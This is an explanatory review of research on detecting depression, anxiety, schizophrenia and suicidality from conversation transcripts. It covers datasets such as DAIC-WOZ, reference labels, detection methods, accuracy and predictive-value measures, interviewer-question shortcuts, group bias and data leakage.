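# Detecting depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and suicidality from conversation transcripts: methods, datasets and validation

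## What it means to detect a disorder from a transcript

Transcript-based detection of mental disorders uses software to judge, from the words of a conversation, whether a person has a condition such as depression or is at risk of suicide. The transcript is a written record of the person's spoken or typed conversation with an interviewer, clinician, counsellor or chatbot. The approach is appealing because clinicians are scarce and psychiatric diagnosis already relies largely on what people say when asked the right questions.

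Researchers have little material to work with. In *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) found 45 collections of free text from outside social media, published between 2004 and 2025. Of these, 33 cover depression, 12 anxiety, 11 suicide and only 5 schizophrenia. About 62% are in English. Many contain no conversation, only hospital notes, essays or suicide notes. Social media posts are far more plentiful, but usually nobody has examined the people who wrote them. In *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025) point out that these posts generally lack clinical validation.

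### What goes in and what comes out

The talk in a transcript can be ordinary. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with 553 American adults, who all answered the same five questions in the same order. They described the previous day from waking to sleep, then a recent hard experience, how they coped with it, another unpleasant event, and a good one. They spoke for up to three minutes per question, and the average transcript is just under 3,000 words. None of the questions is about symptoms, so the software has to detect depression, or its absence, from answers like a firefighter's account of a first big incident.

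Other interviews ask directly about symptoms, which changes what a program can recover from the transcript. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) used language models to estimate scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, a list of symptoms that a clinician rates for severity. The people interviewed were at clinical high risk, meaning they had sought help for mild or brief psychotic symptoms and might later develop psychosis. Some interviews followed a set schedule that systematically covered hallucinations and unusual beliefs, while others were open and varied widely in content and length. The paper explains the models' uneven results by noting that a transcript mostly contains information about whatever the interviewer asked, and much less about movements and mannerisms, which a clinician in the room would see.

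The output is usually a yes or a no, but it can also be a severity score, as with the rating scale, or a forecast. The form of the output matters less than the question it is meant to answer, and the field has three such questions that are easy to confuse.

Recognising a present disorder means deciding whether the person is ill now, which a clinician can check within days by examining them. Rating present risk means judging how much danger the person is in now, as a counsellor does during a crisis call. Researchers can usually compare the software's rating only with another judgement. To check a prediction of a later event, such as a first psychotic episode or a suicide attempt, researchers must wait months or years. Success at one of these tasks is not evidence of success at another. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists measurement,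 screening, help with diagnosis and forecasting as separate uses of an assessment tool.

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* tests how well models rate symptoms people already have, although its title suggests forecasting. It uses 4,691 interview segments from 556 assessments of people aged 12 to 30, each segment paired with a researcher's rating of how severe and how frequent a symptom was. The group includes young people who may later become psychotic.

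### Four conditions and their traces in language

**Depression**, in the sense of a major depressive episode, has a fairly exact definition in the DSM-5, American psychiatry's current diagnostic manual. *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016), from the US government's mental health and substance abuse agency, SAMHSA, lists the criteria. A person must have at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including either depressed mood or loss of interest in almost everything. The other seven symptoms are changes in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, visibly slowed or agitated movement, fatigue, worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble thinking or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The symptoms must also cause real distress or impairment, and the person must never have had a manic episode. A transcript of a fifteen-minute conversation about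 last week may contain nothing about past manic episodes. According to the World Health Organization's overview *Depression*, about 5% of adults had depression in 2019.

The best-known sign in language is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which psychologists read as self-focus. The background review in *Linguistic markers of emotional reactivity and their association with anxiety* adds negative emotion words, hesitations and tentative phrasing. These signs are all weak. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* pooled participants' responses across several language tasks and correlated word use with symptom scores. (A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Participants with higher scores had a less positive tone (*r* = −0.32) and used "we" less (*r* = −0.25). The larger correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the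 variation in symptoms, and "I" was not among the significant results. Use of "I" also did not track severity in *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a Korean study, possibly because Korean speakers often leave the pronoun out.

**Generalised anxiety disorder** is excessive worry about many things, on more days than not, for at least six months. The person finds the worry hard to control and has at least three of six other symptoms: restlessness, fatigue, poor concentration, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep (SAMHSA, *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Generalized Anxiety Disorder Comparison*, 2016). Three of the six are also symptoms of depression. Other anxiety disorders include panic disorder, social anxiety and the phobias. According to WHO's *Anxiety disorders* (2025), 4.4% of the world's population has an anxiety disorder.

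Anxious people are thought to use more negations and more absolutist words such as "always" and "never". In *In an Absolute State*, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone call absolutist words a marker specific to anxiety, depression and suicidal ideation, but a program might need to tell those three apart. In the crossover trial, the only pooled feature that correlated with anxiety was the use of "cognition" words (*r* = 0.26), which correlated almost as strongly with depression.

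**Schizophrenia** differs in that disordered language can be part of the illness itself. The DSM-5 requires two of five kinds of symptom over a month: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech, grossly disorganised or catatonic behaviour, and "negative" symptoms such as reduced emotional expression. At least one must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech, and signs of disturbance must last six months in all. WHO's *Schizophrenia* (2025) describes disorganised thinking as often showing in "jumbled or irrelevant speech", and lists very limited speech among the negative symptoms. Software that measures whether one phrase follows sensibly from the last is therefore meant to measure something a psychiatrist would also listen for. Many people with schizophrenia speak coherently, though, and for them the evidence has to come from what they report. The condition is rare, affecting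 0.43% of adults according to WHO.

**Suicidality** covers thoughts and behaviour of very different severity, and is not itself a disorder. *Definitions*, from the US public health agency CDC, defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. It defines a suicide attempt as self-directed, potentially injurious behaviour with some intent to die, which the person survives, and suicide as death from such behaviour. A person can have suicidal ideation for years without making an attempt.

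Word use is only weakly linked to suicidality. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* reports that, among 6,962 users of a chat counselling service for children and adolescents, suicidality correlated with negations at 0.18 and with "I" words at 0.11. In a sample this large, these correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are far too weak to identify which individuals are suicidal. In *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans*, where recordings averaged about 71 words, no feature of word use distinguished suicidal from non-suicidal speech once the researchers corrected for the number of features they tested. Word use may be more informative when people are asked directly about suicide. In *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, a study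 of Chinese speech, past-tense markers, verbs and prepositions in answers to such a question were associated with higher risk.

### Where the labels come from

A model learns from labels, such as "depressed" or "not depressed", and researchers score its output against them. The procedure that produces the labels is called the reference standard. Researchers cannot show that a model is more accurate than its reference standard, because they count every disagreement between the two as the model's error.

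The most demanding procedure is the structured diagnostic interview, in which a trained person asks fixed questions and makes a formal diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues took their labels from one such interview, the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM. Scales that a clinician fills in after talking to the patient are nearly as demanding. The most common one for depression is the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has 17 core items. These scales measure the severity of an illness, so researchers who want a yes-or-no label must choose a cutoff.

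The next option is the clinician's note, meaning whatever diagnosis a doctor recorded during ordinary care. In a health record, it is often a code from the International Classification of Diseases, such as F32.9 for an unspecified single episode of major depression. Researchers can collect these diagnoses with almost no effort, but doctors may have reached them in different ways.

Questionnaires are cheaper than a new examination because people fill them in themselves. The PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had each of nine problems, which correspond to the DSM's nine symptoms of depression. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27, and a total of 10 or more is the usual cutoff for probable depression. The PHQ-8 is the same questionnaire without the item on suicidal thoughts, so PHQ-8 labels don't cover suicidality. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven items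 and has a maximum score of 21. All three are screening instruments based on self-reported symptoms, so a clinician might or might not diagnose depression in someone who scores 10 on the PHQ-9.

Finally, the label can come from the text itself. Annotators read the transcript and mark what they think it shows, and researchers report how often two annotators agree beyond chance, commonly using Cohen's kappa. This is sometimes the only option, for instance with anonymous conversations. A model that does well on these labels has learned to agree with the annotators, who may all have missed the same thing. Puspo and colleagues describe a collection of Thai forum posts labeled by the crudest method, a keyword search. They also found that most papers give no reason for choosing one instrument over another.

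### Four families of method

Word counts are the oldest approach and the easiest to inspect. A program such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) uses dictionaries to calculate what percentage of a person's words fall into each of dozens of categories, such as first-person pronouns, negative emotion, family and death. A simple statistical model, often logistic regression, then combines the percentages into a probability, using weights that anyone can read. But the counts leave out word order and context, so "I'm not sad" adds to the sadness score.

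Testing dozens of categories also makes chance findings more likely. *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts* describes an earlier study in which 84 people let a phone app sample their speech for two weeks. The researchers correlated 67 LIWC categories with four measures of mental health, for a total of 268 correlations. In one of these, people with more generalised anxiety used fewer words about reward (*r* = −0.29, *p* = 0.007). About two of the 268 correlations would be at least that strong by chance alone.

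**Word and sentence vectors** replace the dictionary with geometry. A model that has processed a great deal of text turns each word or sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

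The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers use the vectors in two ways. They can measure the similarity of neighbouring phrases throughout a transcript to get its semantic coherence, which schizophrenia studies use as a stand-in for orderly speech. Or they can condense the whole transcript into one vector and train a small classifier on it. Long transcripts need an extra step, so Zhu and colleagues cut each one into overlapping chunks, computed a vector for every chunk, and combined the vectors by taking the average or highest value in each position.

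With **fine-tuned transformers**, the language model itself learns from the labelled transcripts. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word as a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "down" gets different vectors in "I've been down" and "I sat down". It is first trained on a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled transcripts, adjusting the network's weights so that its outputs match the labels. A network with many millions of weights can easily memorise a few hundred transcripts. One partial remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Zhu and colleagues applied LoRA to RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. They trained on 80% of the participants and tested on the other 20%, so nobody's words appeared in both sets.

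**Prompted large language models** need no labelled transcripts for training. The researcher pastes the transcript into an instruction and reads the reply. In their published prompt, Zhu and colleagues tell the model that it is assisting mental health professionals, ask whether the response shows "signs of a psychiatric disorder", and require a yes or no without reasoning. The prompt names no particular disorder, although they scored the replies separately for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Prompting also transfers easily between languages. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, the model assessed non-English transcripts as well. But small choices can change the answers. When Zhu and colleagues fed Meta's LLaMA-3-8B chunks of about 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and averaged its answers, it identified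 95% of the depressed participants. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, it identified 85%.

### Measures of accuracy

A model that catches 95% of true cases may also flag many healthy people. Every yes-or-no system produces four counts: true cases it flags, true cases it misses, healthy people it flags and healthy people it does not flag. The measures below combine these counts in different ways.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who are true cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. Zhu and colleagues' depression results show how far these measures can diverge on the same interviews.

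| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.865 | 0.284 | 0.380 |
| Prompted LLaMA-3-8B, 1,024-token chunks | 0.224 | 0.938 | 0.259 |
| Sentence vectors with a classifier (XGBoost) | 0.830 | 0.214 | 0.261 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.640 | 0.786 | 0.379 |

GPT-4.1 Mini, an older, small OpenAI model, has the best accuracy in the table but misses seven in ten depressed people. Its figures imply that about one in seven participants was depressed, so a program that answered "no" for everyone would have had an accuracy of about 0.85. The fine-tuned RoBERTa has almost the same F1 and finds most of the cases, but the published figures imply that only about a quarter of the people it flags are depressed. A clinic could not tell from accuracy or F1 whether a model tends to miss depressed people or to flag people who are not depressed.

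Quoting the best value of each measure is misleading when the values come from different models. The paper's abstract reports "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" for PTSD. A classifier on sentence vectors reached 89% accuracy but detected only 29% of the cases. LLaMA-3-8B reached 98% recall, but its accuracy was 25% because it labeled nearly everyone as having PTSD.

Macro-F1 and AUROC are also common in this literature. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for the ill and the F1 for the healthy, so a program that always answers "no" scores below 0.5 however rare the illness. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to models that output a score. It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff, so it does not show how many false alarms a working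 system would raise. Arnaout and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on mental health from computational linguistics venues and found that half relied only on standard technical metrics such as accuracy and F1.

For a person whom the software has flagged, the figure that matters is positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is among the people screened (the prevalence):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

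The share of flagged people who are actually ill depends on how common the illness is, even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 0.80 and the model screens 1,000 people, half of them ill, which is close to the proportion in many research samples. It flags 400 of the 500 ill people and 100 of the 500 healthy ones, so 80% of those flagged are ill. If only one person in ten is ill, it flags 80 of the 100 ill people and 180 of the 900 healthy ones, so about 31% of those flagged (80 of 260) are ill.

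At a prevalence of 5%, WHO's figure for depression among adults, about 17% of the people flagged have the disorder. At 0.43%, the figure for schizophrenia, under 2% do, which means about 58 false alarms for every true case. Even these low shares assume that the sensitivity and specificity measured in a study hold up among the general public.

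## Depression in interviews with a virtual interviewer: the DAIC-WOZ corpus

The most widely used transcripts in research on depression detection come from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), a set of 189 interviews in American English. Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced the larger collection that includes them in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. Other papers have cited it more than a thousand times, according to a rough estimate by Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) in their paper *DAIC-WOZ*. They also showed that a model can score well on the corpus without using any of the participants' words.

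### How the interviews work

The interviewer is Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team at the University of Southern California developed her, aiming for a program that could interview people on its own and pick up signs of depression, anxiety or PTSD. The team first recorded 120 face-to-face interviews to learn which questions and reactions kept people talking. They then built Ellie, but had two hidden operators control her, one choosing her words and the other her gestures. The "WOZ" in the corpus's name stands for "Wizard of Oz", the term for a setup in which a person secretly runs an apparently automatic system.

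The operators could choose only from 191 fixed utterances: 87 interview questions, 26 prompts to continue, 24 neutral noises such as "uh huh", 30 expressions of empathy or surprise, and 24 miscellaneous phrases. The wording was therefore the same for every participant, but the sequence varied. DeVault and colleagues noticed that the operators seemed to rely on a subtle understanding of what an answer implied when they decided to ask for more. Ellie's half of a transcript therefore partly reflects how an attentive human reacted to the participant.

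The interviews last 7 to 33 minutes and average 16, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Database*. The participants were US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. Each filled in the PHQ-8, and those who scored 10 or more, the usual cutoff, are labelled as depressed.

### The split, the extension and the faulty files

The official split assigns 107 interviews to training, 35 to a development set for comparing versions of a model, and 47 to a test set for the final score. These sets include 30, 12 and 14 depressed people, respectively. The organisers of the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge, a series of competitions, originally withheld the test labels, and many researchers still report only their development scores. Those scores tend to be too high because researchers also use the same 35 people to choose their models' settings. In Kang, Chou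 and colleagues' *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026), a system combining participants' words with the timing of the exchange had a macro-F1 of 0.804 on the development set and 0.669 on the test set.

An extension, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which software controlled Ellie, bringing the total to 275 people. They are split into training, development and test sets of 163, 56 and 56. According to the manual, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the training and development sets mix human-controlled and automatic interviews, and only the test set is entirely automatic, although papers sometimes describe all of E-DAIC that way. The released transcripts come from speech recognition and contain only what the participant said.

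The original files have several known faults. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database* lists three transcripts without any of Ellie's words, and two sessions in which a staff member walked in, once to fix the equipment and once to silence a participant's phone. Patapati (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification*, found four more transcripts that were out of sync with the audio, and a wrong label for participant 409, who scored exactly 10 on the PHQ-8 but was labeled "not depressed".

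Patapati repaired these ten sessions by hand, while Kang and colleagues excluded them, so their scores are based on slightly different data. Researchers have also disagreed about the cutoff for depression. Mancini, Tanevska and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health*, point to a 2023 paper that required a score above 10, where most others required 10 or more. Mancini and colleagues knew of no way to report errors or to get corrections into the distributed files.

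### From a transcript to a prediction

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used a typical fine-tuned model based on Mental-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa further trained on text about mental health. Most interviews are too long for such a model, so they cut each one into 300-word windows that overlap by 80 words, keeping every question together with its answer. The model labels each window "depressed" or "not depressed", and the person gets the majority label. They split the participants into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four.

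The model found 53% of the depressed women and 39% of the depressed men. The majority vote across windows may explain some of the misses, because someone who talks about weeks of sleeplessness in one window and about travel and work in all the others can easily be classified as not depressed.

Prompted models can take in the whole interview at once. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, argue that a single question about a long dialogue produces superficial answers, and break the task into steps:

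1. The model extracts what the participant said about family, work, mental state and medical history.
2. It writes an overall summary, which becomes a fifth theme.
3. For each theme it scores three verdicts (depressive, healthy and neutral) and writes a reason for each score.
4. The program weights each score by how certain the model was while writing the reason. It measures certainty from the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. If one word was far more likely than the rest, certainty is high.
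5. The program adds up the weighted scores for each verdict, giving *p*₊ for depressive, *p*₋ for healthy and *p*₀ for neutral. It flags the person if

(*p*₊ + *p*₀) / (*p*₋ + *p*₀) ≥ 1

With these default settings, the neutral evidence does not affect the decision, because the ratio is at least 1 exactly when *p*₊ is at least *p*₋.

Lyu and colleagues tried the procedure on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It improved macro-F1 over an ordinary prompt for 19 of them. Lyu and colleagues then compared the best open model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with five larger commercial models.

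| Model | Macro-F1, DAIC-WOZ | Macro-F1, E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B with Dep-LLM | 0.818 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary prompt | 0.685 | 0.596 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.696 | 0.626 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.691 | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.668 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.657 | 0.689 |

The DAIC-WOZ scores are consistent with a test on 47 people. If so, Dep-LLM found 10 of the 14 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 33. It classified 40 people correctly, three more than Claude Opus 4.6, but Lyu and colleagues had picked the best of 21 models by its results on this corpus. Qwen2.5-14B, a much older and smaller model than Claude, scored 0.766 with an ordinary prompt.

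Papers often report much higher scores for models trained on the corpus. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) compares several models on the development set. GPT-5.5 scored 0.763 with four worked examples in its prompt, while PsyGAT, a trained network that represents an interview as a graph of linked utterances, scored 0.900. Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues presented PsyGAT in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026). They added interviews written by a language model to the real ones and describe all three of their sets as mixtures of real and synthetic sessions, so it is unclear whether their own score comes from real people alone.

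The wording of a prompt also determines what counts as evidence. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had models fill in the PHQ-8 for each participant under five sets of instructions. One set required the model to treat any symptom the participant had not mentioned as absent. Another required it to use every cue, including tone and avoidance. A researcher could reasonably choose either, but the first would give a reticent person a low score.

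### Models given only Ellie's questions

In published results, models that received Ellie's questions along with the participant's answers tended to outperform models that received only the answers. Burdisso and colleagues suspected that models could infer the depression label from the questions themselves. The usual explanation had been that the questions provide context, since "yes" means little without the question.

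To find out, they trained each of two networks twice, once on the participants' words and once on Ellie's. One network was Longformer, a transformer built for long documents. The other was a graph convolutional network, which links each interview to the words it contains and learns how strongly each word is associated with depression. They trained the networks on the 107 training interviews and evaluated them on the 35 development interviews.

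Longformer had a macro-F1 of 0.72 when it used only the participants' words and 0.84 when it used only Ellie's. The graph network's score rose from 0.85 to 0.88 with the same change. The researchers deliberately exploited the flaw by flagging a person only if both versions of the graph network agreed. This raised the score to 0.90, the highest then reported on the corpus from text alone.

These differences amount to only a few people. Based on the published scores, Longformer misclassified nine people using the participants' words and five using Ellie's, while the graph network misclassified five and four, respectively. The evidence that Ellie's words are *more* informative than the participants' is therefore weak. It is much harder to explain away the finding that her words are informative at all, because her training vocabulary is 232 words and she has no symptoms.

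Burdisso and colleagues took the words that each version of the graph network associated with depression and marked their positions in every interview. The words were scattered throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they were mostly in a single stretch past the halfway point, where she asks about past experiences with mental health problems. The researchers checked this by training Longformer on half of Ellie's words at a time. The model scored 0.84 with the second half alone, the same as with the whole interview, and 0.60 with the first half.

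In participant 381's interview, for example, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. When the participant says yes, Ellie asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy, and why they stopped. People who answer no do not get these follow-ups, so a model can infer the answer from Ellie's next line. The graph network classified this participant using only four such questions. It did not use the question about diagnosis, which Ellie may ask anyone.

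This is a shortcut with some predictive value, because people with a history of treatment are more likely than others to be depressed now. But a model that relies on it identifies people who have seen a therapist. It would be of little use in a clinic where every patient has done so, and it would miss people who are depressed for the first time or have never sought help.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on E-DAIC and on ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus of 116 people whose labels come from clinicians' diagnoses. Neither corpus supplies the interviewer's words, so they used speech recognition to transcribe both speakers. They also reported test scores for DAIC-WOZ, which the 2024 paper had not. The table gives macro-F1.

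| Interviews | Network | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
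| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ANDROIDS, average of five folds | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, average of five folds | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The effect now looks weaker on DAIC-WOZ itself. Longformer's advantage from using Ellie's words shrank from 12 points in 2024 to 2 points in the new development results, and it reversed on the test set. Most likely, the shortcut is real but the development set exaggerates its value. Even the graph network trained on participants' words scored 0.85 on the development set but only 0.59 on the test set, so the shortcut cannot explain all of the inflation in published scores.

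ANDROIDS shows by far the largest effect and is the strangest case. The interviewers were human and were told to say as little as possible, yet their words alone separated patients from controls almost perfectly. The network relied on questions about family, work and the past week, which do not obviously follow from a diagnosis. Watawana and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the interview. The interviewers may also have spoken differently to people they knew to be patients, which would be a more serious flaw because the label would have shaped the conversation. In E-DAIC and DAIC-WOZ, the most informative questions were again about treatment ("Do you still go to therapy?", "Do you feel therapy is useful?"), along with "How do you cope with that?".

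The simplest remedy is to train on the participant's words alone. Kang and colleagues do this, and use Ellie's turns only to measure timing.

### Whether prompted models take the same shortcut

Defenders of prompted models reply that a shortcut of this kind has to be learned from labels, and a model that is not trained on the corpus is not given any. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) makes this argument for its own system, in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reads an E-DAIC interview and returns one number, the probability of depression. A trained classifier receives this number but not Ellie's words, their order or their position, so no part of the system could learn to associate a question about therapy with the label "depressed".

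This is correct as a point about training, and the commercial models' scores give it some support. If those models depended heavily on the operators' follow-up questions, they should do worse on E-DAIC, where software led more of the interviews. But the average macro-F1 of the five commercial models in Lyu and colleagues' comparison is nearly the same on both, at 0.695 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.685 on E-DAIC. PsyGAT, which was trained on the interviews, drops from 0.900 to 0.714. The comparison is rough, however, because the automated Ellie also asks people about their therapy.

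But a large language model has already learned from its general training that people in therapy are often depressed, and it can identify who has been in therapy from either side of the dialogue. When Lyu and colleagues removed the medical history theme from Dep-LLM, macro-F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.734, and the scores imply that the system found 8 of the 14 depressed people instead of 10. Only removing the mental state theme caused a larger drop. A difference of two people is weak evidence, and medical history may include current complaints as well as past treatment. Still, the result is what one would expect if the model were using treatment history as evidence of present depression.

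The reply is weaker still when the prompt includes worked examples, because a model can pick up a pattern from them without any change to its weights. Patapati's prompt for GPT-4 included four complete transcripts with their labels, and Ellie's turns were among the text. The reply therefore covers only prompts without examples, and even then the model could infer an association it had not learned. The direct test would be to repeat Burdisso and colleagues' design by giving the prompted model only Ellie's turns and checking whether it still does better than chance.

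### Differences by sex and ethnicity

A score for the whole corpus can hide large differences between groups. Junias and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, prompted with one to five labelled interviews. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.50 for guessing. The GPT-4o-mini figures are for prompts with one labelled interview.

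| Group | Depressed people | Mental-RoBERTa | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Men | 19 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| African American | 9 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 21 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Both models did better for women. GPT-4o-mini found 74% of the depressed men, close to its 81% for women, but only 38% of the men it flagged were depressed, compared with 67% of the women it flagged. Part of this second gap would exist even if the model's error rates were the same for both sexes, because depression was less common among the men.

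The ethnic differences vary by model. Among the ethnic groups, Mental-RoBERTa performed best on White participants, while GPT-4o-mini performed worst on them. Mental-RoBERTa missed every depressed Hispanic participant, but there were only three. Junias and colleagues report very small *p*-values for several of GPT-4o-mini's differences, but these come from 20 repeated runs on the same corpus. They are evidence that the gaps persist when the prompt's examples change, but not that the gaps would appear among new people.

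The 23 women and 19 men make 42 depressed people, which is the number in the training and development sets, but the full corpus has 56. Junias and colleagues describe a sample of 186 participants, so they appear either to have left out the 14 depressed people in the test set or to have counted them as healthy.

They also tried to make Mental-RoBERTa fairer by changing what it was penalised for in training. One version added a penalty for the largest gap in error between any two groups. This version was close to perfect on their measure of fairness, which compares only the groups' sensitivity. It detected 98% of depressed African American participants, 100% of depressed Hispanic participants and 98% of depressed white participants, but it did so by flagging nearly everybody. Only 12% of the Hispanic participants it flagged were depressed, and balanced accuracy was below 0.60 in all three groups.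 Another version trained the model on whichever group it was currently performing worst on. This kept balanced accuracy between 0.65 and 0.78, although three-quarters of the Hispanic participants it flagged were not depressed.

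## A 2026 audit of depression benchmarks: rankings, leakage and transfer

In a 2026 review, Fisher and colleagues counted 131 published estimates of how well language-based models detect depression, 73 of which used DAIC-WOZ or a corpus derived from it. Takehiro Ishikawa and Jon Duke, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, cite that count in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (May 2026), which tests such estimates in four ways. They scored a model only on people it had not been trained on, checked whether E-DAIC's official test set ranks models reliably, tested whether two systems with nearly perfect results also worked on other corpora, and looked at which passages of an interview raise a model's score.

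### One person at a time

For the first test, Ishikawa and Duke set aside one of E-DAIC's 275 participants, trained a model on the other 274, and tested it on the one they had set aside. They repeated this for every participant, so the result covers all 275 people, while most papers report on the 56 in the official test set.

The model had two inputs. The first combined vector representations of the participant's own words with simple timing features, such as the length of each turn. The second was a probability of depression from gpt-oss-120b, which first predicted the participant's answer to each PHQ-8 item. The sensitivity and specificity below are calculated from the published counts.

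| Input | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's words only | 0.621 | 0.647 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b's probability only | 0.686 | 0.825 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Ishikawa and Duke know of no higher macro-F1 than 0.723 under this procedure, though few researchers have used it. Most of the performance came from the language model, whose probability alone ranked people better than the combined model did. The trained part helped only with the yes-or-no decision. However, a clinic could not take the language model's probability literally, because the best cutoff was about 0.15, far below the obvious choice of 0.5.

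The combined model flagged 54 of the 86 depressed participants and missed 32, for a sensitivity of 54/86, or 0.63. It left 155 of the other 189 unflagged and wrongly flagged 34, for a specificity of 155/189, or 0.82. Of the 88 people it flagged, 61% were depressed. But nearly a third of this sample is depressed, which is much more than a family doctor would expect. At a prevalence of 10%, the positive predictive value is

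PPV = (0.628 × 0.10) / (0.628 × 0.10 + 0.180 × 0.90) ≈ 0.28

In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, the model would flag about 63 of the depressed people and 162 of the others, so about 28% of those flagged would actually be depressed. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* also counts 86 cases at the usual PHQ-8 cutoff and reports that the yes-or-no labels distributed with the two corpora contradict the scores of six participants.

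### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test people reaches a model during training. The most damaging form is subject leakage, where the same person appears in both the training and test sets. Researchers often cut interviews into turns or short clips to get more training examples, and if they then split the clips at random, the same people end up in both sets. Every clip carries its speaker's label, so a model can get the answer right by recognising the speaker. Keeping all of a person's clips in the same set prevents this.

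Leakage can also happen when the training and test sets share no speakers. Researchers may tune a model on the same people they report results for, as many do with DAIC-WOZ's development set. They may rescale the data using averages that include people in the test set. A language model's pretraining data may also include the transcripts or their labels. Ishikawa and Duke consider this unlikely for E-DAIC because access to the corpus is controlled, but they could not inspect the model's training data to confirm this.

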